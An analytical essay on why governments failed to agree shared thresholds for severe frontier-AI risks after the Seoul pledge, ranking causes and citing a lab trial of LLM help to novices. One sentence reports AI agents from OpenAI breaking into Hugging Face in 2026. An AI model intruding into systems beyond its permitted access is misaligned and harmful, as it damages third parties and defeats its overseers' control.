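AISI may be able to supply some of the missing detail. On 12 October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of the new challenges facing companies that build frontier models. Best-practice advice can't replace a threshold, though, because a developer can follow it perfectly and still end up with a model that is too dangerous to release.

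AISI was also preparing proposals for international technical standards, which Burnham's government expected it to publish before the G20 leaders met in Florida in December. Britain is well placed to write them. According to the Associated Press, the American equivalent of AISI receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's budget. Burnham has also offered companies AISI's expertise for independent evaluations of their models, and he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

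The British government is considering a law that would require companies to report serious AI incidents, which would implement part of the compact's second principle in Britain. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the government wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing". Britain could turn to this coalition if some members refused to sign, but without the United States and China it would have the same weakness as the call from Norway and Finland.

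Companies have been more willing to support general principles. On 4 December executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon went to Buckingham Palace, where King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI. One is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National reported that the principles were not meant to shape future regulation. None of those it quotes sets a limit that a model could exceed.

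That day Burnham still planned to present his ideas later in the month in Florida, where G20 leaders were due to meet at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. The American hosts wanted the leaders to adopt the Carolina Principles formally, so Burnham would be asking for common standards at a meeting expected to endorse lighter regulation. AISI's standards could still matter if they defined which test result, or how much help to a novice, should oblige a developer to act. Britain would then have a concrete threshold to propose to other governments, which it had not had in Paris.

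## Why governments set no shared thresholds

No signatory of the Seoul pledge had a concrete threshold to offer other governments at the Paris summit, though Britain may have one in 2027. No minister or official who worked on the pledge seems to have publicly explained why it lapsed. The explanations come from people who attended the summits, analysts who followed them and researchers who study thresholds, and some are based on little more than the order of events.

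Six causes are plausible. France changed the summit's agenda, and governments changed in London and Washington. Nobody was responsible for the pledge, and the science was not ready. Countries that wanted to lead in AI had reason to avoid limits on themselves. Company frameworks and EU rules may also have made government thresholds look unnecessary. Each cause would have left different evidence. For example, if France had kept finished proposals off the programme, at least one finished proposal would exist.

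### France changed the agenda

Many people who valued the earlier summits blame the French organisers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the Paris summit, writes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that discussions of risk were "excised" from it. Participants who wanted to talk about security threats or company safety frameworks had to hire rooms in hotels around the city. Meanwhile, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president announced a €200 billion fund for Europe.

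The French summit was also much bigger. Britain had limited the Bletchley Park summit to 100 people from 30 countries, while France brought together more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the larger size made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract investors.

This explains why thresholds got so little attention in Paris, but not why governments had none to present. Ministers could have met their deadline by circulating a short paper, without a place on the French programme. The pledge did get an official side event, but no government brought a draft. France was also not solely responsible for the leaders' text. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations.

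The French summit's theme of "action" could have suited the pledge. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, wanted concrete steps rather than more voluntary commitments. In line with that aim, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposed before the summit that each country formally commit to helping develop thresholds.

A milder version of this explanation is more convincing. French officials had said before the Seoul summit that safety would be only one of five topics at their own summit, so officials elsewhere may have decided that hardly anyone would read a threshold proposal and worked on other things. This would fit what happened, but nobody has confirmed it. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly concludes that work on security risks needs its own meetings and should not compete with jobs, culture and inclusion. The ministers in Seoul had instead tied their deadline to a summit that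 another country would design.

### Governments changed in London and Washington

Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he and many others underestimated how fast political priorities were shifting. If new governments had simply dropped the pledge, work on it should have slowed soon after each took office.

There is little sign that Britain's change of government reduced official concern about severe AI risks. Labour took office six weeks after the Seoul summit, and that November the AI Safety Institute said it was still working on specific thresholds. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". His government then refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because the statement contained too little about national security. The handover may have delayed work on the pledge and removed the ministers who had personally promised to lead it.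 This is a guess, because nobody seems to have published an account of the handover.

The dates rule out much of this explanation for the United States. President Biden was in office for all but the last three weeks between the Seoul pledge and the Paris summit. His administration chaired the first meeting of the institutes' network and chose the topics, which did not include thresholds for weapons or loss of control. Donald Trump had won the election about two weeks before that meeting, and other governments had good reason to wait and see what he would do. That could explain slow progress over the winter, but not the lack of a draft in the summer and autumn.

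The new US administration matters more for what happened afterwards. After Vice-President Vance's speech in Paris, governments that wanted to extend the deadline would have had to do so without the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

Even so, the Trump administration did not reject every kind of threshold. CSIS reports that the administration disliked the Paris statement's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected a narrow security agreement to be easier for Washington to accept, because it would not regulate the whole economy. He was partly right, since Trump's June 2026 order had the National Security Agency set a threshold for AI hacking. But that threshold is secret and American, whereas the ministers in Seoul had wanted to develop theirs with other countries, companies and academics.

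### Nobody was responsible for the pledge

The ministers gave their plan no lead country, staff, budget or duty to report back. The Centre for Future Generations came closest to identifying this as the problem. Its proposals for Paris were mostly about organisation and included a shared research agenda (perhaps with the OECD as chair), regular revisions of the thresholds, and a permanent body that might grow out of the institutes' network.

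If the lack of an owner was the main cause, similar work that did have an owner should have fared better under the same host and the same changes of government. It did:

| Work | Who was responsible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | A team led by Yoshua Bengio | Came out about a week before the Paris summit |
| Company safety frameworks | Each of the 16 companies, for its own | Ten companies had one by around the deadline |
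| Joint testing of AI models | The institutes' network, with the United States in the chair | A first joint test and a joint statement within six months of Seoul |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, working for the European Commission | Finished in July 2025 |
| Severe-risk thresholds | Nobody | No proposal |

The International AI Safety Report is the most useful comparison with the thresholds pledge, because governments launched it through the same summits and wanted it by the same date. Bengio's team showed an interim version in Seoul, collected comments from industry and civil society in the autumn, and presented a draft to the OECD's expert group in November. More than a hundred people contributed. The report was ready for the French summit, though the organisers gave it little prominence.

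It was also an easier job, because scientists can describe what AI systems do and record where they disagree, while setting a threshold requires governments to choose between opinions. The table's other rows show the same limit. Each member of the network kept the right to weigh risks for itself, and the EU's experts let companies decide how much risk was acceptable. A lead country would probably have produced a draft, but the draft might well have left open the hardest question, which is how much risk to accept.

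The OECD had the ability to work on thresholds but no mandate to settle them. In *Seeking your views*, which opened its consultation, it promised that the results would inform "further research, analysis, and products", not that they would lead to a proposal to ministers. According to the OECD, one member at the expert group's November meeting suggested handling internal disagreements by publishing the range of opinions instead of seeking consensus. This is a sensible way to run a research project, but ministers cannot adopt a range of opinions as a limit.

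There are two objections to this explanation. First, Britain was in practice a partial owner. It had expert staff, had said it intended to define thresholds, and had a mailbox for ideas, yet it published no draft. It had no authority to convene the other signatories, but it did not need any to write its own paper. Second, governments usually put someone in charge of what they badly want, and in the same statement ministers gave the institutes several other tasks. The lack of an owner may therefore be a symptom of weak commitment, and only a negotiator could say whether ministers forgot to appoint one or preferred not to.

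### The science was not ready

Several experts the OECD consulted doubted that anyone could set good thresholds yet. Schuett and colleagues report that one participant in the public consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm. If this doubt stopped governments, we would expect some of them to have tried to write thresholds and given up, or at least to have said that the evidence was too weak.

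The evidence was weak. Ministers had listed as a severe risk a model that could "meaningfully assist" someone in making a biological weapon. The obvious way to define that phrase is to measure how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. The few public studies of hands-on laboratory work before the Paris summit were short or had ten or fewer participants.

The largest public trial came a few months later. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks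 in the summer of 2025.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was not known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a method, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. The researchers mainly wanted to know how many would complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who marked the samples did not know which group each one came from.

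In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. So few people succeeded that the comparison provides very little evidence. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

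Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (less likely to succeed with AI) to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

Other results also suggest that the AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. It is not obvious which of these results a government should count. A model that helps more people get halfway may be dangerous if an attacker has more than eight weeks, but harmless if no one can complete the last step.

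If governments had agreed in Paris that a model crosses the threshold when it makes novices twice as likely to succeed at such tasks, the best estimate of 1.4 would have put the models of mid-2025 below the line. But the interval includes 2, so one government could have cleared them and another refused, both citing the same trial. Even that result took some 22,000 hours of laboratory work by volunteers and a further six months to publish, by which time the companies had newer models.

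The trial also casts doubt on expert judgement, the main substitute for such evidence, which AI risk models rely on heavily. Experts wrongly expected AI to more than double the success rate. The trial's designers also expected cell culture to be hard for novices, because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

Hong and colleagues note that participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, so their tasks were easier than a real attacker's. But many participants used the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skilled users, or people using later models with better tools, might gain much more, and the researchers warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

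So the science was a serious obstacle to a numerical threshold for biological weapons. It was a much smaller obstacle to the pledge, which only required ministers to identify dangerous capabilities and propose a point at which they became severe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had used the same science to write thresholds in words, and OpenAI did not need a trial to make its wording more exact than the ministers'.

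The experts did not insist on numerical thresholds either. When Schuett and colleagues asked whether thresholds should be numerical or at least expressed as ranges, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any of their 98 statements. No public record shows a signatory trying to write a threshold and giving up for lack of evidence.

Scientific doubt probably did more to limit what the EU and the network wrote. Both had people working on the problem, and both stopped before saying how much risk was too much. But they could also have stopped because the question is political, since better measurements would not have told them how many deaths to accept in exchange for a useful technology.

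### Countries wanted to lead in AI

CSIS saw the Paris summit as a sign that AI had become a source of geopolitical competition rather than cooperation. A country that hopes to lead in AI may worry that a limit will slow its own companies while rivals carry on. China had stayed out of the pledge, so any threshold set under it would not have applied to Chinese companies.

Competition explains reasonably well why countries with important AI companies held back, but less well why the rest did. France and the EU were competing for investment during the summit, and Vance promised to protect America's lead. But only five of the 27 countries that signed the pledge (Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States) were home to any of the 16 companies that made commitments in Seoul. The other 22 had much less to lose, and none published a proposal.

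Some of those countries may have had a different worry, that rich countries were using "safety" to restrict their access to AI. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact on digital cooperation, recalled this suspicion among some developing countries in an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg for the podcast Global Dispatches. They feared an equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which a few countries keep a technology that the others give up. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Seoul pledge, and a list of dangerous capabilities drawn up mainly in London and Washington might have looked to them like the start of such a regime.

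Dwan was describing a UN negotiation, so applying her account to the pledge is an inference. She also sees a newer consensus forming around safety and risk management. The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI, whose early signatories included Kenya and South Africa, fits that view.

The pledge was also too weak to worry governments much, because a proposal for discussion binds nobody. A country could have tabled one and later voted against it. Competition therefore better explains why governments did not adopt shared limits than why they did not draft any. For example, in the network's statement of November 2024, ten members, including the United States under Biden, agreed on how to assess risk but left each other free to decide how much to accept.

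Competition also affects who can check a threshold. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill, and only new legislation could change that. In September 2026, the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had completed their own reviews, according to a Politico report cited in the paper. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

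For those 17 days, Britain could not have tested the newest American models against a threshold of its own, however well written. An institute that relies on goodwill may also hesitate to set a threshold that its partners' next model would exceed. Nobody has said this influenced AISI, and it had already tested 16 models by the time it was supposed to be drafting thresholds. The European Commission has had legal powers to test models itself since August 2026, but it still has not said what result would be unacceptable. A legal right to test models would make a British threshold enforceable, but it would not by itself make ministers choose one.

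### Companies and the EU were already doing it

A government may decide that setting its own thresholds is no longer urgent when companies are publishing theirs and the EU is writing rules about them. Nobody seems to have admitted to this reasoning, so the evidence for it is circumstantial.

Both the Paris statement and the institutes' joint statement mentioned the companies' commitments but not the ministers' pledge. The EU's AI Act, which covers Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, became law ten weeks after the Seoul summit, and officials there who wanted thresholds could reasonably have expected the code of practice to set them.

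The timing does not fit well with the idea that governments were relying on the companies or the EU to set thresholds. Most governments would have had to start drafting in the summer or autumn of 2024, when many of the 16 companies had not yet published anything and the EU's experts had hardly begun. Leaders who were relying on company frameworks would probably also have promoted them in Paris, but CSIS noted that the companies did not present their frameworks there and used the stage to promote new products.

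Experts who advised governments at the time did not regard the companies' work as a substitute for government thresholds. In the OECD's survey, respondents clearly rejected the idea that companies should set thresholds alone for now and governments should take over later (−1.03 on a scale from −2 to 2). The rejected approach is close to what has happened so far, except that governments have not taken over.

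This explanation fits the period after the Paris summit better. Jackson and colleagues note that the Seoul company commitments, the EU's rules and California's SB 53 all call for developers to assess severe risks but leave the methods largely undefined. Each new law that gave companies this job made it easier for the next government to do the same. New York's legislators, for example, dropped their ban and brought their act close to California's.

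The pressure returned, however, while company frameworks were still in force. In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, and within weeks leaders of 20 countries were asking for an institution that could act on capability thresholds. Governments seem to respond more to incidents than to whether companies have rules.

### Whether common thresholds would have been premature

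Some people think governments were right not to set thresholds, whatever their reasons. Members of the OECD's expert group questioned whether thresholds were the right tool. In the consultation, 14 participants warned that limits on training compute can quickly become outdated. People may also game any measure that becomes a target. Hong and colleagues conclude that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models".

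The history of nuclear power gives this view some support. Jackson and colleagues trace modern risk estimates to a 1975 American study of reactor safety, the first large-scale attempt to calculate the chance of a disaster by breaking it down into smaller failures. Commercial reactors had been running for years by then, and engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose AI system.

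Later events show how a hasty threshold could have gone wrong. If governments had relied on the specialists' forecasts of how much AI would help novices in the laboratory, they would have overestimated the models of mid-2025 and perhaps restricted useful tools unnecessarily. A hacking test score written into an agreement would have stopped being useful by September 2026, when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and OpenAI had to build a harder test.

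The best reply is that a threshold can be a written definition rather than a test score. OpenAI defined Critical cyber capability in April 2025 and could still use that definition to judge Astra 17 months later, even though it had to replace the test. The definition had flaws, and OpenAI was by then planning to rewrite the whole framework. But the definition lasted long enough to slow down a powerful model, and it gave OpenAI more to work with than governments had.

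Koessler and colleagues also expect a limit on risk to outlast a list of required safeguards. They accept that governments would find it very hard to agree on an acceptable level of risk, and see this as a reason to begin early, while there is time to argue properly. Companies already implicitly decide what level is acceptable whenever they release a model, so waiting leaves that decision to them.

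The Centre for Future Generations proposed a way to set thresholds despite the lack of data. Regulators of radiology and food safety often set interim limits by expert consensus when experiments are scarce, then tighten or loosen them later. The Centre suggested starting with three capabilities that companies and the EU had already identified (helping to synthesise biological agents, self-replicating, and altering and improving their own code), together with an upper limit on training compute. Experts would turn these into measurable limits where they could, and the summits would revise them regularly.

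The plan depended on the summits agreeing to update the interim limits, and the leaders in Paris did not do so. An interim limit that nobody updates is worse than a company's framework, because the company has a reason to maintain its framework. Countries with strict rules might also be stuck with a bad limit, because changing it would require the consent of 27 others.

There were therefore strong reasons not to set a binding numerical limit in February 2025, but weak reasons not to produce the discussion paper that ministers had promised, since even a poor draft would have given other governments something to correct. Concern about acting too early is also unlikely to be why governments produced nothing. No signatory is on record as having decided that thresholds were premature, and Britain was saying the opposite three months before the deadline.

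### Ranking the explanations

Governments produced no proposal by February 2025, and none of them took up the pledge again afterwards. An explanation can account well for one of these facts and poorly for the other, so the ranking gives most weight to the missed deadline, which the ministers had set themselves.

| Rank | Explanation | What it accounts for | How much is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
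| 1 | Nobody was responsible | The missing draft, and the lack of any follow-up | The missing owner is on record. That it caused the failure is an inference from comparable work |
| 2 | The science was not ready | Why nobody agreed on numbers | The difficulty is well documented. That it stopped ministers from writing a draft is an inference |
| 3 | Countries were competing | Why governments kept the right to judge risk for themselves | The American and French ambitions are on record. The motives of most other signatories are not |
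| 4 | France changed the agenda | Why leaders ignored the subject in Paris | The change is well documented. That it discouraged drafting is an inference |
| 5 | Governments changed | Why the United States would not revive the pledge after January 2025. Very little before then | The American position is on record. Any effect of the British change is a guess |
| 6 | Companies and the EU took over | Part of the silence after Paris | Almost entirely inference |

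The second and third explanations are close in importance, and someone who thinks the Seoul signatories were never serious would rank competition higher. It ranks lower here mainly because 22 countries without a leading AI company were just as inactive as the five that had one. Measurement problems affected everyone who tried to write a limit, including companies with a strong incentive to make their thresholds look precise.

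The change of government in Washington came three weeks before the deadline, so it does little to explain why governments missed it. It would be the second most important reason if the only question were why nobody revived the pledge. The change of government in Britain had little visible effect.

France's agenda ranks only fourth, although it is the most popular explanation among people who attended the summit. It is easy to see because the summit took place in public over two days. Ministries had failed to draft anything over the previous eight months, when they were busy with other work and few outsiders were watching.

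New evidence could change this ranking of explanations. If a British or American draft from the autumn of 2024 came to light, it would matter less that no one was responsible for the pledge, and more who kept the draft from being published, whether French organisers, a new administration or nervous colleagues. If officials' emails showed that someone had suggested a drafting group in Seoul and other countries had refused, competition would become the main explanation, because governments would have deliberately left no one responsible for the pledge.
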